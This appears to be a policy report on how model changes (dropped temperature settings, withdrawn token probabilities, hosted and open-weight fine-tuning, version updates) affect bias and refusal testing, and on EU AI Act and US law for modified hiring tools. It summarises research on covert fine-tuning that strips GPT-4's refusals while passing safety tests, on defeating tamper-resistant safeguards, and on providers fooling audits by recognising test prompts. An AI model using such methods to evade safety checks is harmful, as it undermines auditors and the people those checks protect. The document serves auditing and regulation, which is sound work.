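Many deployers reach a model through an intermediary, a company that offers many providers' models through one API. One intermediary, OpenRouter, silently ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7, so the request succeeds but the model answers with the default settings. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same behavior for Claude Sonnet 5 and includes an example request in which setting the temperature to 0.5 has no effect.

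A provider can instead return an error, which is annoying but makes the problem visible. The forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400* records a case in which the coding tool Cursor kept sending a temperature setting to Opus 4.7 through Amazon's Bedrock service. The requests failed, a user complained, and Cursor's staff identified the bug. EvoLink argues that the dangerous period is when a provider ignores the setting, because nothing alerts the customer.

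Suppose an employer sets the temperature to zero so that identical applications get identical answers, but the intermediary drops the setting. A simple check is to send one borderline application ten times. If the model returns yes 60% of the time at the temperature actually in use, the chance of ten matching answers is only 0.6%. A six-four split would be hard to explain unless the setting were inactive, but a few differences don't prove that it is inactive, since answers can vary slightly even at temperature zero. The application must be borderline because, when one answer is far more probable than the other, the model will repeat it at any ordinary temperature.

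An intermediary can also start applying a setting that it used to ignore. OpenRouter ignored its standard reasoning-effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models until 22 June 2026, when it began passing the setting on to Anthropic. A deployer whose code had always set effort to low could therefore have got a different configuration that day without changing the code.

### What users and auditors lose

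Users can no longer raise the temperature to get stranger writing suggestions or lower it to get repeatable labels. They can ask for variety or consistency in the prompt, but that gives them only rough control. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, two developers reported moving back to GPT-4.1, one of them because the missing setting had broken their code and they couldn't get reliable behaviour from GPT-5. Restricting settings on new models can therefore keep people on older models, whose safety test results may be worse or out of date.

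Outside auditors lose more when a provider stops reporting token probabilities. The forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error from OpenAI's API, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" (a logprob is the logarithm of a token's probability). Tamkin and colleagues used these probabilities to measure how strongly Claude 2.0 leaned towards "yes" on each of their 9,450 questions. Without them, an auditor has to ask each question repeatedly and count the answers. By the earlier formula, estimating one probability to within five percentage points takes 738 answers, or about seven million for the full set of questions. An auditor who wants only the average gap between groups needs far fewer answers, but may miss a handful of questions on which the model discriminates heavily.

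The refusal experiments showed that rare failures are even harder to find by counting. An auditor who can see token probabilities might spot a dangerous opening to a response with a single request.

Losing access to token probabilities matters less for models that reason before they answer, because the probability at the final token mostly reflects the conclusion already reached in the reasoning. OpenAI could still give approved auditors access to the probabilities without restoring them for everyone.

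### Controls on hosted fine-tuning

When a customer fine-tunes a model through a provider's service, the weights stay on the provider's computers. The provider can therefore check the training data, test the fine-tuned model and refuse to serve it.

When OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, it said it would screen training data with its moderation software and with GPT-4. By 2025 it was also testing each fine-tuned model in 13 categories of harmful content, such as hate and self-harm, and blocking customers from using any model that failed too many tests in one category. These measures may partly explain why GPT-4o-mini became safer in Fraser and colleagues' experiment, while the open-weight models they tested became less safe.

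Data screening can do little to stop benign fine-tuning from weakening a model's safety. Screening is meant to catch harmful examples, and the everyday instructions in Alpaca contain almost none, yet training on them weakened refusals in most of Cao and colleagues' models. Screening can also miss deliberate misuse. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) used training examples that each looked innocent to produce a version of GPT-4 that acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time. Their model also passed the safety tests, so testing the fine-tuned model isn't sufficient either.

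Testing the result is still the more useful control for ordinary customers, because it can catch unintended damage. The obvious gap in OpenAI's tests is fairness. A model that recommends men more often than women, in polite language, could pass every category. A provider could add a standard set of paired applications to its tests with little extra work, though the customer would still have to test its own task.

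The simplest control is to offer less fine-tuning. OpenAI lists fine-tuning as unsupported for GPT-5 and for the chat version of GPT-5.2. It is also winding down its self-serve fine-tuning service, while Google Cloud still offers one.

Closing these services removes one source of untested models, but firms that need a fine-tuned model may instead download an open-weight one and train it privately, with no screening or required tests.

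### Training open weights to resist modification

Providers of open-weight models can't check what people do with the models after downloading them, so some researchers are trying to train models whose safeguards survive further training.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) developed one such method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Ordinary safety training asks whether the current weights behave well. Their method asks whether the weights would still behave well after someone had tried to change them. In simplified form, it looks for weights θ that minimise

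L_keep(θ) + λ × average over a of L_resist(a(θ))

Here a(θ) is the model after a simulated fine-tuning attack a. L_resist is high if the attack restores the dangerous ability, and L_keep is high if the model loses its ordinary abilities. The developer chooses λ to set how much resistance matters relative to usefulness. During training, the software repeatedly attacks a copy of the model, measures how well the attack worked, and adjusts the original weights to make such attacks less effective.

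The safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning in the researchers' tests. But the method trains against a limited set of simulated attacks, and a real attacker can use one outside that set. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that small changes to the fine-tuning set-up could defeat both this defence and another. Sometimes a change in the random details of training was enough. They concluded that tests can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are.

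A more promising approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion weights. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. The filtering didn't noticeably harm their other abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

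Filtering training data and training against simulated attacks do little for the problems that benign fine-tuning causes. Filtering works against weapon-building because it removes specialised knowledge the model would need. Insulting someone or preferring one applicant to another takes no such knowledge, so there is no obvious text to remove. Training against simulated attacks could in principle target fairness, but the developer would have to decide which disparities to prevent before knowing what the model will be used for. A model that resisted all change would also be useless to the many customers who have good reasons to fine-tune it.

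### Detecting a changed model

If nobody can prevent a change, a deployer or auditor may at least be able to detect it. The most direct test compares answers from the API with answers from a reference copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed this idea in *Model Equality Testing*. A test of this kind has five steps:

1. The tester chooses some prompts and collects several answers to each from the reference model.
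2. The tester sends the same prompts to the API, with the same decoding settings, and collects the same number of answers.
3. Software scores how similar each pair of answers to a prompt is. In the simplest version, it counts the positions at which the two texts match.
4. The software calculates how much less similar answers from different sources are than answers from the same source.
5. To see how large that difference could be by chance, the software mixes all the answers together, splits them at random many times, and recalculates it each time. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the random ones, the tester concludes that the models differ.

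The quantity in step 4 is the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = (average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the API) − 2 × (average similarity between them)

For yes-or-no answers, the similarity can be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. If the reference model answers yes 60% of the time and the API answers yes 50% of the time, the average similarity is 0.52 within the reference model's answers, 0.50 within the API's and 0.50 between the two, so MMD² is 0.02. If both answer yes at the same rate, MMD² is zero. Subtracting the variation within each source keeps sampling noise from being mistaken for a change in the model, much as the medical study separated noise from bias.

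Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered, including by quantizing, watermarking and fine-tuning them. With an average of only ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. They then tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights. With a 5% false alarm rate, chance alone would explain only one or two of these.

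A positive result doesn't show that the API has become less safe or less fair. Some of the eleven services may have quantized the model to save money, and quantization often leaves overall bias scores about the same. The test is best used to decide when to repeat the fairness test. It takes 250 answers from the API (ten for each of 25 prompts), compared with 17,600 for the full grid in the CV example, so a deployer could run it every week and repeat the fairness test only after a positive result. Some of its prompts should come from the fairness test, because a change might affect only the model's answers about CVs.

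Nobody outside the company that makes a closed model, such as Claude or GPT-6.2, has reference weights for it. A deployer can instead save a set of the model's answers on the day of its fairness test and compare later answers with them. This shows whether the model has changed since the test, which is what the deployer needs to know, but not whether the model tested was the one advertised.

Testers can detect a change in a model with far fewer requests if they can see token probabilities. A tester who only counts answers needs about 390 before the change and 390 after it to have an 80% chance of noticing that the model's yes rate on one prompt has fallen from 55% to 45%. The probability of a yes shows that shift almost directly. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly requested a single token and compared the average log-probabilities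 over time. They averaged the values because these vary slightly between identical requests. Their test could detect a single step of fine-tuning and cost about a thousand times less than earlier methods.

This method works only if the API reports the probabilities. OpenAI withdrew them for its reasoning models, which removed the cheapest way to monitor those models for changes, as well as a way to measure bias.

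Both kinds of test also assume that the provider treats test requests like any others. A dishonest provider that recognised the test prompts could send them to the original model and all other requests to a cheaper one. Auditors can make their prompts harder to recognise by changing them and mixing them with ordinary traffic.

### Pinned versions and provider updates

A deployer can avoid some changes by pinning, which means requesting a fixed version of a model. OpenAI offers GPT-5 under a general name and under a name that ends in its release date, 2025-08-07. It describes these dated snapshots as a way to keep performance and behaviour consistent. But for the chat version of GPT-5.2, OpenAI lists only a name ending in "latest". Deployers can't always tell from the name whether a version is fixed, since Anthropic describes "claude-opus-5" as fixed even though the name has no date.

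The difference can affect safety. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 100 sensitive questions. The share answered directly fell from 21% to 5% for GPT-4 and rose from 2% to 8% for GPT-3.5. A customer who used the general name for either model would have switched to the June version automatically.

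Pinning fixes the weights but not necessarily the rest of the configuration. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made Claude's answers worse, and pinning a version did not protect customers from them. One fault was in the code for choosing among the most likely tokens, and sometimes removed the most likely one. Another sent requests to the wrong servers, and at its worst affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic described the faults in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and admitted that its evaluations had not detected the problems users were reporting.

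Users often can't tell whether a model has changed. Before the release of Opus 4.7, many complained that Opus 4.6 had got worse. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports speculation that Anthropic had weakened it to save computing power. Anthropic denied that any changes were meant to redirect computing resources to other projects, which leaves open whether it made changes for other reasons. Complaints like these are weak evidence, because people notice bad answers more once they suspect a decline. Comparing the model's answers with a set saved a month earlier would have been much more informative.

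Some features change which model answers a request. For example, Anthropic offers an optional service that sends certain requests refused by Claude Opus 5 to another model, which Anthropic selects according to the type of refusal. A deployer that turns this service on should test refusals with it running, since the other model may answer a request that Opus 5 refused.

Defaults can also change when a deployer moves to a new version. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists a default reasoning effort of "medium", where Opus 5 used "high". Setting the effort explicitly only partly preserves the earlier behavior, because Opus 5.5 tends to reason more than Opus 5 at the same level. Opus 5.5 also has a biology filter that Opus 5 lacked, and customers can no longer turn reasoning off.

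Deployers eventually have to make such moves because providers retire old versions. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. According to its *Release notes*, it announced a year later that the model would leave its API on 30 November 2026 and recommended Sonnet 5.5 instead. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* promises the model's availability on Amazon Bedrock only until September 2027, a year after its launch. A fairness certificate for a pinned commercial model may therefore last little more than a year. A deployer that tested Sonnet 4.5 at a temperature of 0.2 had two months to test a replacement, and could not keep that temperature if it moved to Anthropic's newer models.

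## When EU law treats a changed model as a new one

Deployers have practical reasons to retest a model after they or the provider change it, and in the European Union the AI Act of 2024 sometimes legally requires them to. The Act has one set of rules for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, and another for general-purpose AI models, such as Llama or GPT-6.2. A model becomes part of a system when someone builds it into a product. The high-risk rules depend on what a change does to the system. The rules for general-purpose models depend mostly on how much computing power the change used, so they can easily miss a change that used little computing power but had a large effect.

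### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

The European Commission's *AI Act* web page lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. Providers of hiring tools do this assessment themselves.

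Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, made after a system is on the market or in use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A substantially modified system counts as a new system and needs a new assessment.

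Recital 128, an explanatory passage, is broader. It covers any change that "may affect" compliance and lists a new operating system as one example. Recitals help courts interpret a law but aren't binding. Under this broader wording, many of the changes in the earlier experiments could count, since they might affect bias or accuracy.

Compliance is especially hard to judge for fairness. Providers of high-risk systems must have ways to detect, prevent and correct biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, but the Act sets no maximum gap between groups and has no equivalent of the American four-fifths rule. If a new system prompt lowers a tool's selection-rate ratio from 0.90 to 0.82, the provider can't tell from the text of the Act whether this affects compliance.

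Article 25 makes anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system its provider, with a provider's duties. An employer that modifies a hiring tool this way could then have to assess and document it as if it had built the tool itself. Anyone who makes an ordinary system high-risk by changing its purpose also becomes its provider. For example, a company that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it only writes a prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

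The original provider must then give the new provider the information and technical access it needs, unless the original provider had clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. However, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), notes that the Act doesn't appear to require modifiers to tell the original provider what they have done.

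The new assessment can reuse some of the old one. The Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules, doesn't require repeating tests on aspects of a product that a modification doesn't affect. Those aspects are easy to identify when a machine gets a new handle, but hard to identify when a model is fine-tuned, because training on everyday instructions can weaken its refusals of harmful requests.

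### Changes planned in advance

The definition excludes changes that the provider foresaw, so a provider can reduce later work by making the first assessment broad. If it tests its tool at temperatures from 0 to 1 with two system prompts, and includes the whole range in the assessment, it has a good argument that an employer who chooses a setting in that range has not substantially modified the tool.

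Article 43(4) applies the same principle to systems that continue to learn while in use. Changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and described them in the technical documentation. The system's performance must still stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. US regulators do something similar for medical devices.

CERRE describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice for the vendor, who can pay more for a broad assessment or do a narrow one and leave more of the work to customers who change something later.

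Vendors can plan ahead for changes to decoding settings by testing them on a grid, but planning for fine-tuning is much harder. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) knew of no method for calculating in advance how far fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour, and doubted that one would appear soon.

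A vendor could still state in the assessment, without predicting the results, that it will retrain the tool every month and release each new version only if it passes the same paired-CV test as the original. It is uncertain whether regulators would accept such a plan, but they could check whether the vendor followed it.

### Hiring tools and the employer who moves a cut-off

CERRE works through the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. In the main version, the retailer also starts to use the tool to choose existing staff for promotion, gives it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds analysis of applicants' videos. If the first assessment didn't anticipate these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification. CERRE's four variations are harder to classify:

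| Change | Why it might matter | What makes it hard to classify |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its jobs | The tool affects more people, in jobs for which nobody assessed it | The general purpose, ranking outside applicants, stays the same |
| The retailer retrains the tool on the latest 12 months of applications | Performance may shift slightly between demographic groups | The data are of the same kind as before, and retraining is routine |
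| The retailer adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off | Different people get through | No code or training data changes, and the vendor supplied the controls |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Accuracy may change significantly | The first assessment may have anticipated such updates |

The third variation is the most like a change in decoding settings. In an invented example, men's scores average 62 and women's average 60, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. With a cut-off of 70, the tool shortlists 21.2% of men and 15.9% of women, a ratio of 0.75. If the employer lowers the cut-off to 60, the figures become 57.9% and 50.0%, and the ratio rises to 0.86. Raising the cut-off from 60 to 70 would lower the ratio from 0.86 to 0.75, making the tool less fair without changing the model.

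Changing the scoring weights can also affect the ratio. Suppose each score is the average of a skills rating, on which men and women do equally well, and a work-history rating, on which men average four points higher. Giving work history three quarters of the weight would widen the average gap from two points to three. If the spread of scores stayed the same, the ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.66 at the higher cut-off and from 0.86 to 0.81 at the lower one.

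CERRE leaves open whether this employer has made a substantial modification. It lists the case among those that official guidance should clarify, and suggests that a broad enough first assessment might cover it. The vendor evidently expected customers to use the controls it built, but it may not have assessed every setting they allow, and an employer would be unwise to assume that it had.

The same question applies to temperature changes. CERRE's list of changes that might affect compliance includes fine-tuning, new system prompts that unlock capabilities, and altered filters, but not decoding settings such as temperature. However, the legal definition doesn't exclude these settings, because it covers any relevant change to the system, with or without training. An employer could plausibly become a hiring tool's provider by setting its temperature outside the assessed range, if this created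 a large gap between its results for men and women.

The fourth variation can happen by accident if the vendor requests a model by a name ending in "latest". The vendor then has to work out whether its first assessment covers the new version.

The legal status of some uses of a general assistant is unclear even when nobody changes the software. In another of CERRE's cases, a company gives all its employees a chatbot, and some human resources staff use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates while still ranking them by hand. If this counts as a new high-risk purpose, the company becomes a provider because of a few employees' habits. But exempting such use altogether is also risky, because a summary can treat groups differently and influence the person who reads it, as Zollo and colleagues' résumé experiment suggested.

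### Many small changes

Updates that are each too small to count as a substantial modification can add up to a large change. Suppose a tool's ratio starts at 0.90 and each monthly update lowers it by 0.01. After a year, the ratio is 0.78. CERRE suggests that regulators could require a periodic check of whether a series of small updates has together become a substantial modification, but adds that they should weigh this against the extra burden on companies.

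This check would compensate for the narrow reading that CERRE otherwise recommends, under which routine updates would generally not count. CERRE argues that companies might stop improving their systems if every improvement could require a new assessment. The concern is reasonable, especially when an update fixes a known bias. The paper's series had support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though CERRE says its members are not responsible for the content. Companies like these would probably face fewer duties under the narrow reading.

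A change can also affect systems that nobody has modified. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and passes its score to two others, which advise on anaesthetic doses and decide when to raise an alarm after the operation. The first vendor recalibrates its system under a plan declared in advance, so the update probably isn't a substantial modification. But the scores no longer mean what they did when the other two systems were tested, so those systems may perform worse. The Act's definition of substantial modification applies to one system at a time, so it is unclear who, if anyone, would have to reassess the combination.

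### The one-third threshold for general-purpose models

The definition of substantial modification doesn't carry over easily to general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose and no conformity assessment to use as a baseline. The Act also doesn't specify when someone who modifies such a model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a modifier becomes the provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. As a rough guide, a change is significant if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

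For many language models, the guidelines estimate training compute with the formula

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in training. A model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, about the scale of Llama 3.1 8B, therefore took 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. One third of this is 2.4 × 10²³.

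If a firm fine-tunes the model with five passes through 15,000 examples of 300 tokens each, it processes 22.5 million tokens. By the same formula, this takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations.

| Activity or limit | Operations | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3 times as large |
| One-third threshold | 2.4 × 10²³ | – |
| Five passes through 15,000 examples | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | About 220,000 times smaller |
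| One pass through 1,600 examples | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ | About 10 million times smaller |
| New temperature or system prompt | 0 | – |

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned their models with about as many examples and passes as in the third row, and Cao and colleagues weakened the refusals of several models with only 1,600 examples. To reach the threshold, the firm would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, or about 17 billion examples of this length, which hardly any firm will do to improve a customer-service bot.

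A modifier who doesn't know how much compute the original model used, and can't estimate it, should instead use a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. For the 8-billion-weight model, the fixed threshold is about a seventh of the normal one, so this modifier faces a stricter rule. The fine-tuning run would still be about 31,000 times too small to reach it.

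Pacchiardi and colleagues include prompting and sampling methods among the techniques that leave the underlying model unmodified. They count quantization as a modification, but compute isn't a useful measure of it, so a quantized model would fall far below the compute threshold.

### Who counts as the modifier, and what follows

The threshold applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. If the original provider continues to develop a model after the main pretraining run, the European Commission treats the result as the same model. A provider can therefore retrain a chatbot to refuse much more or much less often without creating a new model under the Commission's guidelines. The provider must still keep its documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, continue to assess and reduce that risk. Under the high-risk rules, however, a vendor's own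 update to a hiring tool can be a substantial modification.

In hosted fine-tuning, the provider keeps control of the weights. According to the guidelines, this may be an important factor in deciding who changed the model. If the provider did, the fine-tuned version may count as part of the original model's development.

Even a modifier who crosses the threshold has limited duties. They must document the change, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data, but can leave the rest of the model to the original provider. The documentation covers testing and its results, but these duties don't require any particular test of fairness or refusals. The modifier must also evaluate the new model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and notify the European Commission, but only if the original model has systemic risk.

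### The case for a high threshold

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The aim is to let most developers build on existing models without excessive regulation. In its guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that few current modifications may meet the threshold, and says the threshold is mainly meant for the future, when modifiers may use more compute.

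The guidelines base the threshold on compute because companies can estimate it fairly easily, and because a modification above the threshold probably involves a lot of new data, which makes the copyright and documentation duties relevant. The threshold is relative so that it treats large and small models alike, since training a larger model on the same data takes proportionally more compute.

These are good reasons not to impose a provider's duties on every firm that fine-tunes a model. Thousands of small firms would have to write copyright policies and data summaries, which would not show whether their chatbots still refuse dangerous requests. Lowering the threshold without changing the duties would therefore do little for safety or fairness.

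The threshold is weak because compute is a poor guide to some kinds of change. Pacchiardi and colleagues stress that adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them, so a large amount of compute is a reasonable sign that a model may have gained abilities. But weakening refusals takes very little compute, and the result depends heavily on the data. No compute threshold could separate the two kinds of data in Cao and colleagues' experiments, where everyday instructions weakened Llama's refusals but the same number of maths problems didn't.

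The one-third figure is only an indication, however. The underlying test is whether the change is significant, and the guidelines allow case-by-case assessment. A modification that used little compute but removed the safeguards from a very advanced model could arguably change its systemic risk significantly, and so meet this test. The FAQ makes this reading less likely in practice, because it describes the exceptional circumstances as those in which a modification exceeds the one-third figure. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

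### Measuring behaviour instead of compute

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing how the original and modified models behave. One method rates both models on a set of broad abilities and adds up the differences:

distance = Σᵢ |original level of ability i − new level of ability i|

If one ability falls by 1 and another rises by 0.5, the distance is 1.5. Regulators would treat the model as new if the distance exceeded a limit. The researchers don't propose a limit, because they see this as a decision for policymakers.

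Their other method compares the models' answers to the same questions, with a correction for chance. It uses a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probability agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose both models answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. Two unrelated models with this accuracy would agree about 65% of the time. If the original and modified models agree on 90% of the questions, CAPA is 0.71, and if they agree on 70%, it is 0.13. Their accuracy is the same in both cases, so comparing only overall scores would miss the difference.

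The researchers prefer the ability ratings, because general-purpose models do many tasks and the answer-by-answer method depends heavily on the choice of questions. For the problems discussed here, this dependence is an advantage. A tester could use harmful requests as the questions and count a refusal as the correct answer. The version of Llama 3.1 8B with the weakest refusals in Cao and colleagues' experiments complied with 59% of such requests, up from 0.7%. Its CAPA against the original would be about zero, as if the two models were unrelated. (The measure works less well when both models almost always refuse, because a few answers then determine the score.)

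The ability ratings could miss this change completely, since a model can lose its refusals and remain just as good at everything else. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest adding a profile of the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, but they leave the details to future work. A measure of bias would fit well in such a profile.

Testing every modified model this way would be moderately burdensome, so the researchers also consider proxies that are easier to measure. These include the cost of the modification, the compute used, the amount and variety of the data, and the size of the change to the weights. To find out which proxies work, they would systematically vary the settings of a common method such as LoRA on several models and measure how the behaviour changes. If a proxy predicted the changes well enough, regulators could base a threshold on it.

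In *The Regulation of Fine-Tuning*, Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg (2025) propose a test that combines a compute threshold with a structured search for risks that the modification creates or makes worse. If finding a serious new risk were enough by itself to meet the test, it could cover a small fine-tuning run that made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. But someone has to look for the risk first, and a firm that fine-tunes on harmless data has little reason to suspect one.

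Hacker and Holweg also recommend "federated compliance", in which the original provider and the modifier share the work. This would include joint testing of the original and modified models, and a database of models and their modifications. Joint testing would suit the problem well because the provider already has refusal tests and earlier results to compare with, and the modifier knows what the new version is for. It would be harder to arrange for an open-weight model, whose provider usually doesn't know who has modified it.

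### Dates and missing guidance

The high-risk rules don't yet apply to hiring tools. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone the rules, partly because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. The start date for hiring and other listed uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

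The Act as first adopted also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A modification may therefore bring an older tool under the high-risk rules for the first time.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before the rules began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

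Companies still lack much of the guidance they need for the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk and leave providers' obligations to later documents. In June 2026, CERRE said the guidelines on substantial modification were still to come. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that only one of the technical standards that would help providers show compliance, the one on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

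The Digital Omnibus makes it easier for employers to test their own configurations. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems, under strict safeguards, to process sensitive personal data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this to deployers such as employers, on the grounds that their actions can also cause bias. An employer that changes a hiring tool's cut-off or system prompt can use such data, where strictly necessary, to check whether the change disadvantages applicants from one ethnic group.

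## US rules on retesting and change plans approved in advance

The US has no general law like the EU's AI Act, and no federal rule requires an employer to retest a hiring tool after changing it. But the employer is responsible for the tool's results, and can be liable if a new temperature setting or system prompt makes it reject too many women, however small the change was. Some state and city laws require audits or notices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approves some changes before the manufacturer makes them.

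### Discrimination law and a changed tool

US law distinguishes disparate impact, described earlier, from disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a trait such as race or sex. Zollo and colleagues explain that, for algorithms, lawyers often take disparate treatment to mean using the trait as a direct input to the decision.

Changing the temperature for all applicants is neutral, so it would normally raise only a disparate impact claim. A system prompt could raise either a disparate impact or a disparate treatment claim. Suppose an employer finds that its tool favours men and adds the instruction "when two candidates are close, prefer the woman". The tool now uses sex to decide, and a rejected man could sue for disparate treatment.

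If an AI tool is configurable, a rejected applicant can also propose one of its other settings as the "less discriminatory alternative" that can defeat an employer's business justification. In the invented CV test, the selective prompt had a selection-rate ratio of 0.72 at temperature 0 and 0.81 at temperature 1. A woman rejected at temperature 0 could argue that the employer should have used temperature 1. The employer could reply that it needs repeatable answers, and a court would have to decide whether that need is real. Test results for many settings therefore help applicants as well as employers, which may discourage some vendors from collecting them.

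### Whether the vendor is liable too

The leading case on vendors is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells recruitment software, and Derek Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use it, all of which rejected him. Some rejections came immediately or in the middle of the night, according to HR Dive, so he inferred that software had made them. He sued in February 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

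Federal employment laws define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer (JD Supra, *OFCCP Week In Review*, 2024). In July 2024, in Mobley's suit against Workday, Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be an employer's agent if employers delegate traditional hiring functions to it. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not plausibly alleged that Workday intended its tools to discriminate (Law and the Workplace, 2024). She allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed.

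In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that this law makes an agent directly liable for its own conduct, so Workday's liability doesn't depend on its customers' liability. The plaintiffs also argued that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same tools to hire its own staff, but Lin struck out this theory because they had added it without permission.

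The case now depends partly on how customers configure Workday's features. More than 15,000 people have joined a group claim for age discrimination, and the plaintiffs want to bring further claims as nationwide classes. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to refuse the classes and break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that two different companies built the three disputed features, using different training data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had enabled a feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

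Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she accepts the argument about configuration, applicants may have to prove their cases separately for each employer, often with too few people to show a statistically significant gap. If she rejects it, a vendor could face one large case covering settings that hundreds of customers chose. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. Workday denies that they discriminate and says its customers keep full control of hiring.

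An earlier ruling in the case makes it harder for outsiders to compare configurations. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a May 2026 order that let Workday withhold its bias-test data under attorney-client privilege. Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the purpose of legal advice, and Workday had not given it to a regulator. Stating in a public fact sheet that it tests for bias did not oblige Workday to disclose the results. The court also found that Workday does not control its customers' applicant data, so the plaintiffs must seek it from employers, some of which had told them to ask Workday.

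### Federal enforcement since 2025

Applicants now get less help from the federal government. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which had supported Mobley's argument about vendors in 2024, gave its staff until the end of September 2025 to close pending charges based only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department dropped its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

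The order left the law in place. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main employment discrimination statute, in 1991, and private plaintiffs can still sue under it. But an individual applicant usually can't see the tool's settings or how it treated other people, while the EEOC can demand an employer's records. Losing federal investigations therefore matters most for changes that nobody outside the company can see, such as a new temperature setting.

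### New York City's yearly audit

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and the employer publishes a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law.

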